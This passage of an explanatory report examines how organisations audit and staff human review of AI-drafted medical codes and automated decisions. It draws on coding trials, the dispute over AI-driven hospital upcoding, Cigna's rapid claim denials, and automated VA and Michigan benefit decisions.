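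The office would do better to sample the affected records separately. It can pull the records that contain new, deleted or revised codes, or older codes that the AI is likely to use in their place. If it audited 60 of the 120 records, it would expect to find about 30 errors, too many to attribute to chance. It should do the same after the vendor changes the model or a hospital changes its note templates.

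Daily counts can provide an earlier hint of a problem. The office can track the share of drafts above the threshold, the average number of codes per record, and how often the AI uses each common code. If the AI hasn't assigned any new codes by the middle of October, someone should find out why. Stable counts are weak evidence that the codes are right, because the AI can replace one wrong code with another and leave the totals unchanged.

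### Keeping logs and stopping automatic release

ICO recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason. Overrides alone are not enough for an audit, because the missed errors are in the drafts that reviewers accepted. For every record, the office should keep:

- the original draft and its confidence scores
- the version of the model and the edition of the codes
- the threshold and any rule that decided whether a person saw the draft
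- the reviewer's name, changes and reasons
- the final codes and any later audit result

These details let the office trace an error to its source and find other claims that share it.

The ICO also expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance, but it does not set the numbers. Many coding offices aim for 95% accuracy, a figure CodaMetrix traces to a Medicare standard designed for dollar amounts rather than coding accuracy. An office should base its own limit on the consequences of its errors.

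Suppose the invented office will tolerate errors in up to 3% of the records it releases unreviewed. It could start automatic release only when the top of the interval is below 3%, which for a sample of 300 means no more than three errors. An office with a true error rate of 2% would usually fail that test, so it would need to begin with a larger sample, such as 1,200 records, where it could find up to 24 errors and still pass.

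Once release is under way, the office could stop it whenever a monthly sample of 300 contains ten or more errors. If the true error rate stayed at 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one month in twelve. If the rate doubled to 4%, the office would have about a 76% chance of stopping in the first month and about a 94% chance within two.

If auditors find the same unsupported, expensive code in several records, the office should stop releasing claims with that code the same day, without waiting for the monthly count. Continuing to send them after that could violate the False Claims Act. The office also has to review earlier claims, going back at least to the last audit that tested for the problem.

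Stopping everything would send another 6,000 drafts a month to reviewers who normally handle 4,000. If they rushed, they could catch a smaller share of errors just when the AI was least reliable. The office should decide in advance which types of record it can stop separately, who would code them, and how long the claims can wait. The ICO similarly suggests agreeing how long the fallback will run while developers fix the system. After the vendor reports a fix, the affected records should pass the starting test again before the office releases them unreviewed.

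## What the checking costs in time and staff

Suppose a coder in the invented office takes 8 minutes to code a record by hand. A reviewer takes 3 minutes to check an AI draft, plus 5 minutes to correct it if she finds a mistake. Review then saves time when

review minutes + (error rate × catch rate × correction minutes) < minutes to code by hand.

When a person reviews every record, reading it and checking the draft takes 3 minutes, and correcting an error takes another 5. Since 8% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, the average is 3 + (0.08 × 0.7 × 5) = 3.28 minutes per record. Corrections account for only about 17 seconds of that, so the average depends almost entirely on how long a person needs to read the record and check the draft.

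Coders in Scotland take about eight minutes per record. Taiwanese coders average 22 minutes for an inpatient record, according to Dai and colleagues, and complex American inpatient charts take well over an hour each.

Under the rule, a missed error counts as time saved. A reviewer who never corrects anything needs exactly 3 minutes per record, so she looks more efficient than a careful colleague. A study that reports faster work therefore also has to show that the quality of the finished codes did not get worse.

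### Trials with working coders

*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Easy-ICD, a Norwegian tool that uses an older kind of language model than current products. Easy-ICD suggests five to seven codes for each discharge summary, and the coder picks one or more. The trial therefore tested choosing among suggestions rather than full review.

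Between November 2023 and May 2024, 17 people from Norway and Sweden enrolled, and the team analysed the work of 15. Each coded ten long summaries, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. Nine people coded the long summaries by hand and the short ones with the tool, while the other six did the opposite. That produced 300 coded notes.

| Measure | By hand | With the tool | Difference with the tool (95% interval) |
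|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, long notes | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 123 seconds faster (81 to 164 faster) |
| Median time, short notes | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 11 seconds slower (34 slower to 8 faster) |
| Accuracy, long notes | 62% | 67% | 4 points higher (11 lower to 20 higher) |
| Accuracy, short notes | 60% | 70% | 10 points higher (5 lower to 26 higher) |

The saving of 123 seconds on long notes is 46% of the median time by hand. It is smaller than the gap between the two medians because the statistical test estimates a typical difference across pairs of notes. The other three differences could be due to chance. The tool may have made people more accurate, but the results are also compatible with an 11 percentage point loss in accuracy on long notes.

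The mix of nationalities makes the result harder to interpret. The summaries were in Swedish, and six of the nine people who coded the long ones by hand were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who used the tool. Norwegians can usually read Swedish, but probably more slowly than Swedes do, which would exaggerate the time saved on long summaries. The groups swapped methods for the short summaries, so the same imbalance could have hidden a time saving there.

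The trial covered only diseases of the digestive system. One senior coder set the reference answers, discussing difficult cases with a colleague, so some of the apparent mistakes may be differences of judgment. Even the long notes were far shorter than a typical American inpatient record, which AKASA puts at 50,000 words. Participants rated the suggestions for only 55 of the 150 notes they coded with the tool. The ratings averaged 4 stars out of 5 on long notes and 3.7 on short ones.

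The team had invited more than 100 coders. Some feared that AI would take their jobs, and project staff thought that others saw the trial as a test of their performance. The coders who took part may have been unusually comfortable with new software.

The Taiwanese trial was much larger and took place during a hospital's ordinary work. Dai and colleagues ran it in Kaohsiung for 13 weeks, from October to December 2024. Each week, a schedule assigned every coder to work by hand or with one of three AI models (HAN, PubMedGPT-2 or BioMistral), all small by current standards. Software timed each record from when the coding screen opened until the coder clicked "save". One coder close to retirement refused to use AI and withdrew, which left ten certified coders and 10,688 records.

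Coders worked faster with each of the three models than by hand. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and HAN. The article gives the seconds saved only in a chart, and its text gives only the ranking and the statistical significance. With so many records, even a saving too small to affect staffing could be statistically significant.

The quality of the suggestions does not easily explain the results. When the team tested the models on records from the trial, HAN found only about 17% of the correct codes. If the version that coders used was equally weak, it should have saved them little time, unless they also added fewer of the codes it missed than they would have when coding by hand. The abstract says that coders maintained their accuracy, but the main text does not compare finished records from the manual and AI-assisted weeks.

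The timing of the manual work is another possible explanation. If the coders had rotated evenly through the four arrangements, AI would have assisted with about 75% of the records each month. Instead, the share rose from 37% in October to 80% in November and 91% in December, so much of the manual coding happened early. Anything else that made coders faster during the autumn, such as easier records or a change in staffing, would look like an effect of AI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not adjust for the week. A national change to a new version of the codes ended the trial before the planned rotation was complete.

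The hospital's codes are not an independent reference either. *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, an earlier paper by Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), explains that the hospital's coders assigned them during routine work, after the tool was already in use. Many coders had presumably seen the AI's suggestions. If a coder accepted a wrong suggestion, the wrong code became the reference, so the F1 of 0.779 on these records may overstate the model's accuracy.

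Across 1,947 ratings, coders preferred BioMistral, although PubMedGPT-2 saved more time. Coders with less than ten years of experience were less satisfied than their senior colleagues. Dai and colleagues suggest that experienced coders can use AI to check their own judgment, while junior coders may be unsure how to evaluate its suggestions. These patterns are tentative because the study had only ten coders.

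Results from other comparisons differ on whether AI saves time at all. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (2021), an older study of eight coders, suggestions raised the median F1 from 0.832 to 0.922, but the median time barely changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds without suggestions to 5 minutes 43 seconds with them. Five coders became faster and three slower. Accuracy fell for two coders, both of whom also became slower.

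In the German PET/CT study that Ridley describes, the median time per report was 8 seconds with ChatGPT and 135 seconds by hand. Only one physician used each method, so the gap partly reflects how those two people work. National Taiwan University Hospital claims a much smaller saving, 14% of labour hours. Its staff review the AI's codes case by case and still cross-check 10% of the work manually. This process is closer to full review than Easy-ICD's list of suggestions is.

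### When people read drafts but don't use them

Clinicians who answer patients' messages often ignore the AI's draft. The first field studies of this work, from 2023, used models that are now outdated, but they measured the time clinicians spent in real inboxes.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,679 replies by 122 physicians at the University of California San Diego, 52 of whom received drafts during the study. The drafts were meant to save time, but with them physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they started to reply, probably because they had two texts to read. The extra reading took only about five seconds for a typical message. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and replies were 17.9% longer.

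*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, each used 20% of the available drafts. Pharmacists in primary care used 44%, while the physicians and advanced practitioners they worked with used 15%. The time clinicians spent reading and replying did not change significantly.

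Yet the 73 people who completed surveys before and after the Stanford pilot felt less burdened. Average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion from 1.95 to 1.62 on a 0-to-4 scale. The study had no comparison group, and people who liked the tool may have been more willing to complete both surveys. Still, starting from a draft could make replies less tiring to write even if it doesn't save time.

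Later research has found much the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In live use, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Clinicians did not consistently save time, though many believed the tool had reduced their burden. In one programme that Hu and colleagues describe, the share of drafts used rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but nurses had joined the physicians by then, so physicians may not have changed their habits.

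An office should not estimate staff hours from a survey of how burdened reviewers feel. They might feel less burdened because the AI has removed tedious typing, or because they are checking less.

Discarded drafts also change the break-even calculation. If a coder spends 3 minutes on a draft and then codes the record from scratch, she has spent 11 minutes instead of 8. Even if she accepts the rest unchanged, the office loses time once she discards more than 62.5% of all drafts. If coders discarded 80%, the share that Stanford's clinicians left unused, the average would be 9.4 minutes per record.

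### Staffing the invented office

For 10,000 records a month, the invented times give the following workload. The last row assumes that one full-time person has 133 hours a month for this work, after meetings, leave and breaks.

| | Coding by hand | Full review | Exception review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that a person handles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Coding or checking | 1,333 hours | 500 hours | 200 hours |
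| Correcting drafts | None | 47 hours | 40 hours |
| Total | 1,333 hours | 547 hours | 240 hours |
| Full-time staff | 10 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

Auditing 300 records at 8 minutes each adds 40 hours. Auditing 300 unreviewed records and 300 reviewed ones takes 80 hours, plus time for a second expert to settle disagreements. Auditing would then take up a quarter of all staff time under exception review. An office that codes by hand also needs quality checks, so only part of this time is due to automation.

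Full review takes 307 more hours than exception review. If reviewers spoil 1% of correct drafts, full review leaves only 25 fewer wrong records, or about 12 extra hours for each one. The office might do better to give reviewers an extra minute for each of the 4,000 drafts already in their queue. That would take 67 hours, and if it raised the catch rate from 70% to 80%, reviewers would correct another 68 errors, at roughly an hour each. Nobody knows whether an extra minute would help that much, but an office could test it with planted errors.

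All of these totals rest on an assumed checking time of 3 minutes. If the office saved only 14% of its labour, as National Taiwan University Hospital reports, it would still need about 1,147 hours a month. Each record would take 6.9 minutes on average, and the office could spare one or two of its ten coders instead of six.

A manager can find out how long checking takes by timing reviewers on a random sample of the office's own records. The sample should include AI drafts with errors, and an expert should check the finished codes. If reviewers take 90 seconds per record but miss most of the errors, the result doesn't show how long a proper check takes.

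### Costs outside the timed task

The trials timed people while they coded but did not count the work before and after. Published figures for most of that work are hard to find, so an office has to make its own estimates.

Preparation can take a long time. The Kaohsiung hospital introduced its coding screen in February 2023 and refined it with coders for 20 months before switching on the AI suggestions. The trial also needed training sessions, support from department heads and help from the hospital's computer staff. Some of this work must be repeated whenever the model or the codes change. For example, the baseline test for the invented office has two coders code 500 records each. At 8 minutes per record, that takes about 133 hours, or a month's work for one person, not including the time needed to settle disagreements.

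The calculation above also assumes that every draft takes 3 minutes to review, although exception review leaves people with the harder records. Suppose those 4,000 drafts take 5 minutes each and the other 6,000 would take less, so that the average is still 3. Exception review then takes 373 hours instead of 240, and its saving over full review falls from 307 hours to 174. The vendor could correctly report that its software had coded 60% of records without human help, even though the office saved much less than 60% of its reviewing time.

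Wrong claims create work in other departments. When an insurer refuses a claim or asks for the record, someone has to find the file, write a reply and perhaps send a corrected claim. If a fifth of the invented office's 357 wrong records led to such a dispute, and each took 45 minutes, staff would spend about 54 hours a month on them. An office that compares AI with manual coding should count disputes for both methods, since human coders make mistakes too. It should also include the hours billing staff spend on disputes, which the coding department's figures may leave out.

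Someone also has to draw the audit samples, prepare and remove planted errors, watch for drift and trace a repeated mistake through earlier claims. These jobs need experienced coders, who usually cost more per hour than the reviewers. An office that dismisses its most expensive coders first may have nobody left to do this work.

The office also needs spare capacity. Under exception review, two people could handle the normal queue. If an audit forced the office to stop automatic release for a month, checking the other 6,000 drafts would take about 300 more hours, the work of more than two extra people. If the drafts were too poor to use, coding all the records by hand would take ten people. The office can keep former coders in related jobs, arrange for a contractor, or accept that claims will go out late, all of which cost money.

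### How quotas weaken the review

Managers can use the time saved to reduce staff, clear a backlog or give reviewers longer with difficult records. They can also raise each person's quota of drafts. A quota makes the saving visible, but it can reward reviewers for missing errors.

Suppose a reviewer has 7 hours, or 420 minutes, for her exception queue. Each check takes 3 minutes, so her manager sets a target of 140 drafts a day. But 17% of the drafts are wrong. If she catches 70% of those and spends 5 minutes correcting each one, she averages 3.6 minutes per draft and finishes 117. If she caught every error, she would finish only 109. She can reach 140 by correcting nothing or by spending less time checking each draft.

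When a reviewer notices an error, dealing with it takes longer than checking another draft would, but both records count equally toward her quota. An error she misses will probably stay hidden unless it turns up in an audit. Even an honest reviewer may therefore stop searching the nursing notes for omissions, because that takes longest and usually finds nothing.

The time saved by faster review can be small compared with the damage. If reviewers cut their checking time from 3 minutes to 2, and their catch rate fell from 70% to 50%, the monthly workload would fall by 78 hours, from 240 to 162, but the office would release another 136 wrong records. That is about 34 minutes saved per extra error. A single dispute with an insurer could take longer than that, and the office might also have to make a repayment.

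It is uncertain how quickly accuracy falls as people work faster. The English mammogram readers sped up without measurably missing more cancers, and pathologists did not show automation bias more often under a time limit, but neither group had to meet a quota. No published trial seems to have set different quotas for coders who check AI drafts and counted the errors they missed.

An office that wants a target could base it on the pace at which its own reviewers still catch an acceptable share of errors. The target should allow more time for long records and exclude correction time, so that finding an error doesn't put anyone behind. The office also has to revise the target when it changes the threshold for releasing drafts unreviewed. If more of the easy drafts skip review, reviewers are left with harder records and will finish fewer per day with the same effort.

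## What has happened in billing, insurance and benefits offices

Offices seldom publish how many errors their reviewers miss, so most evidence about checking in practice comes from disputes and official reviews. Only the dispute over hospital bills clearly concerns current AI. The software in the older insurance and benefits cases followed fixed rules, but managers still had to decide how much of its output people would check.

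### Hospital bills and AI coding tools

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents many American health insurers, estimated that more intensive hospital coding had cost its members about $942 million over two years. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the association blames AI billing tools, while vendors say the tools correct years of under-documentation. These tools search notes and laboratory results for more diagnoses the hospital could bill for. Hospitals are supposed to confirm that the record supports each diagnosis, but insurers' claims data doesn't show whether anyone did.

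Hospitals billed 40% of inpatient cases as medically complex at the end of 2025, up from 37% at the start of 2023, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. Secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying groups accounted for $653 million of the added cost. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports this as more than 55,000 extra complex cases, worth about $11,800 each.

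An earlier study by the association's data partner explains how it made this kind of estimate. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, took commercial insurance claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept only the payment groups that have more than one severity level. They then compared what the 2024–25 stays cost with what they would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–23 level. In simplified form:

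extra spending = number of stays × rise in the complex share × extra payment per complex stay

For a hypothetical 100,000 stays, a rise from 37% to 40% at $11,800 per case would add $35.4 million. The increase would be the same whether patients became sicker, coders became more thorough or hospitals began to exaggerate, so the researchers also looked at whether treatment had changed.

The main example was anaemia after heavy bleeding in childbirth. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays, while the share of stays with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. The September analysis found a similar pattern in bowel surgery. Hospitals with the fastest coding growth billed more of these operations as complex, but their patients spent no more time in hospital and had no more transfusions, repeat operations or intensive care.

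Cheryl Ericson, a specialist in clinical documentation, argues in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that coding rules don't require a transfusion for a hospital to report anaemia from bleeding after birth. She is right about the rules. A hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if it led to evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or closer nursing, and doctors usually treat bleeding after birth with drugs and fluids first. A missing transfusion therefore doesn't prove that the code is unsupported, but Ericson accepts that some hospitals probably report this anaemia too often.

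A chart audit provides more direct evidence. One Blue Cross insurer examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. The insurer chose an extreme outlier and used its own obstetrician, and Wennberg and colleagues don't give the number of charts. The audit gives good reason to suspect that hospital system, but it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

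The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker still. In *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says it started with hospitals that had announced their AI use, or whose vendor had, and then found other hospitals with the same billing pattern. At one hospital, a measure of complexity rose 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at others in the state. This is suggestive, but the second group of hospitals were counted as likely AI users because their billing rose, so they can't also be evidence that AI raises billing. Wennberg and colleagues themselves cite research that found hospitals billing for more severe cases between 2012 and 2019, before current AI tools existed.

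Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledges that some of the increase may come from correct coding, but says "the likelihood that this is technology-enabled upcoding is higher" (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association had already answered the earlier claims in August. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the association argues that hospital patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that changes in coding rules have produced more specific diagnoses. It also says that AI makes coding more accurate and that human validation remains essential.

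Some of this is plausible, because if easy operations move elsewhere, the remaining inpatients will be sicker on average even if nobody's health has changed. But an ageing population doesn't explain a threefold rise in one diagnosis among women giving birth. The association also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. That index is calculated using hospitals' billing codes, so upcoding would raise it too.

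The differences between hospitals can support either side. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew most, the complex share rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. The fast-growing hospitals started lower, so they may have been catching up on conditions they used to miss, but they ended 4.4 percentage points above the others. Some of the contrast was inevitable because Wennberg and colleagues picked these hospitals for their growth.

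HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance staff, reports that a provider expert attributes the increase to better documentation. Insurers and providers in a working group described by Axios agreed that coding had become more intensive. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* reports that a second company, Trilliant Health, found the same in outpatient billing at six large hospitals after they adopted AI scribes. The disagreement is mainly about why coding became more intensive and how many of the added codes are right.

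### How to tell upcoding from fuller coding

Claims alone can't show whether a code is justified. A blind audit could compare randomly selected charts from before and after each hospital began using AI. Comparing hospitals that started at different times would help separate the effect of the tools from changes that affected all hospitals.

| What to compare before and after | If coding became fuller | If upcoding grew |
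|---|---|---|
| Codes missing from the claim | Fewer | Little change |
| Codes that the record doesn't support | No increase | More |
| Codes that don't raise the payment | More, along with those that do | Little change |
| Share of added diagnoses that meet clinical criteria | Little change | Lower |

Insurers could already check the third row. Ericson says only about a quarter of diagnosis codes count as complications or related illnesses that can raise a payment. If a tool finds everything that coders used to miss, many of the codes it adds should leave the hospital's payment unchanged. Finding few such codes would still be weak evidence by itself, because a hospital might record valid diagnoses only when they raise its payment.

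Fuller coding and upcoding can occur in the same office. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays, of which 50 lack a code worth $4,400 and another 50 have an unsupported code worth the same amount. The errors cancel out, so the total bill is correct. Reviewers then add 40 of the missing codes but remove only 5 of the unsupported ones. Every change is correct, and the number of wrong claims falls from 100 to 55, but the hospital now overcharges by $154,000 because 45 unsupported codes remain and only 10 codes are still missing.

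When managers reward reviewers for finding revenue, removing an unsupported code looks like a loss. A tool that lists only possible additions makes this worse because it gives reviewers no reason to open a draft that already bills too much. Vendors advertise the extra revenue, and Wennberg and colleagues mention one that promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. That return could come entirely from legitimate billing, but a hospital can't know unless it also looks for overcharges.

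### Cigna's rejected claims

The insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for it. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents.

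This adds up to about 100 hours of review, whereas four minutes per case would have taken 20,000 hours. In the part of ProPublica's report that Consumer Action (2023) reproduces, former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", according to The Hospitalist.

The practice became public through these documents and interviews. Patients' complaints were less likely to expose it, because most of the rejected bills were for a few hundred dollars. Former employees said Cigna knew many people would pay rather than appeal.

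A follow-up report, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes time targets for other decisions. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before an expensive treatment. Cigna called this an average, but Debbie Day, a former medical director, said it was the most time doctors were supposed to spend. She also alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Cigna replied that the scores did not track individual doctors and denied that its algorithm rejected claims without review.

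Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Hospitalist that the patients would probably have a hard time because Supreme Court decisions had made class actions harder to bring. In 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims but let others go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

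The documents are strong evidence of how quickly the doctors approved the denials, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Some of the rejected tests may well have fallen outside the patients' coverage. But a doctor can't read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors reviewed these denials in name only, whether or not the program was accurate.

### Medicare's audits of insurers

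Insurers that run private Medicare Advantage plans can also gain from adding diagnoses. The American Hospital Association cites an official estimate from 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

In May 2025 the Medicare agency, CMS, announced that it would use software to flag diagnoses that patients' records did not support, and have human coders confirm the flags. It planned to increase its team from 40 coders to about 2,000 and to audit about 550 plans a year instead of about 60. The coders protect insurers from false accusations if they read the record rather than just trust the flag. They would also have to check some unflagged diagnoses to find errors that the software missed.

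In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down a 2023 rule on how CMS could recover money by projecting the errors in a sample onto a plan's other payments. The case concerned how CMS had made the rule, not the accuracy of its software. The government also pursues insurers through lawsuits. In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true.

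### Automated benefits for veterans' families

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans who died from an injury or illness connected to their service. Since 2020, software has read the application and death certificate and applied fixed rules. If every rule is met, the software can grant the benefit, authorise payment and write the letter without human review. It sends claims it can't grant to staff.

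The department's inspector general examined these decisions in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (VA OIG, 2026). Of an estimated 8,100 decisions between September 2023 and August 2024, at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural fault in the decision or the letter. Despite these faults, the evidence usually supported the grant. At least 2% of the decisions, or about 160, led to improper payments totaling at least $2.7 million. In one case, the system paid a family more than $22,000 without checking for the required medical evidence, according to the public radio station WHQR (2026).

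Some of the paperwork faults affected only formatting, but others could harm a family later. Many letters left out favourable findings, which are facts or legal points in the claimant's favour that normally bind anyone who decides the case in future.

Staff checked the quality of automated decisions, but with a less demanding checklist than they used for ordinary claims. They mainly checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules. A decision could pass both checks even if the rules left out something the law required. Because the software applied the same rules to every claim, the same faults kept recurring.

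The inspector general shared early findings in March 2025. That month, the department removed from its manual the requirement for a long written explanation in both automated and ordinary decisions. Inspectors then found similar errors in 20 more automated decisions from September and October 2025. By July 2026 the department had improved the checklist, but the recommendation to fix and monitor the automation itself was still open, according to VA OIG.

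In a 2022 law, Congress also required the department to produce a modernisation plan describing how it would follow several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The department's plan did not fully explain that some survivors' claims already went from start to finish without human involvement.

Inspectors in an earlier review judged that 27% of 60 high blood pressure claims handled by an automated system were wrongly decided, Fox News reported. Another review found errors in a payment calculator that lowered compensation for certain complex conditions, according to Dayton Daily News' *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars*. Inspectors based that finding on tests of the calculator rather than on identified veterans' claims.

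People also make processing errors. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases involving reductions in veterans' compensation, or 34%. The two reviews can't show whether people or software are more accurate, because they counted different things as errors and reducing a veteran's compensation is a different task from granting a survivor's benefit.

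The Department of Veterans Affairs has become much faster at processing claims. Its pending survivors' claims fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. Automation may have contributed, but the department also gave these claims priority, and the figures don't measure accuracy.

It now hopes to use generative AI to sort documents and make preliminary decisions on disability claims. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, GAO's chief scientist warned that errors could be hard to detect because even the designers may not fully understand how such systems produce an answer (Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*). Inspectors could trace a recurring mistake by the survivors' software to a written rule, but they may not be able to do that with a language model, so independent checks of its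 finished decisions will be more important.

The Department of Veterans Affairs will also need people to do this work. Its technology office writes the code for the survivors' claims system, and Representative Nikki Budzinski said at a 2025 hearing on AI in the department's health service that the office intended to cut at least 20% of its staff (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

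### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide, without a human check, that claimants had committed fraud. The software looked for discrepancies between workers' and employers' records and sent out questionnaires. If someone did not reply in time, often because the message went to an online account they no longer used, the software could treat that as evidence of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

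Claimants' appeals and lawsuits exposed the errors. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings of fraud and reversed 93% of them. In 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement. The errors are much better established than those in the hospital and Cigna cases because the agency reviewed the individual decisions and admitted that most were wrong.

### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is too little time spent on each decision. A manager can check this by dividing reviewers' total hours by the number of decisions they approved. If the average is less than the time needed to open a file, the approvals are reviews in name only. Cigna's figures would have failed this test by a wide margin. A plausible average doesn't prove that reviewers read every file, because a few long reviews can offset thousands of instant ones.

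Another sign is that errors mostly benefit the same party. The survivors' software could grant claims but not refuse them, so its wrong decisions tended to cost the government money. MiDAS accused claimants, so its mistakes cost them money. In a hospital, a manager has reason to worry if reviewers' corrections almost always raise the bill.

Quality checks can also falsely reassure managers if they mainly test whether the software followed its instructions, as the veterans' department's old checklist did. Managers who can report how many cases the software handled and how much time it saved, but not how many finished decisions were wrong, are relying on outsiders to find the mistakes.
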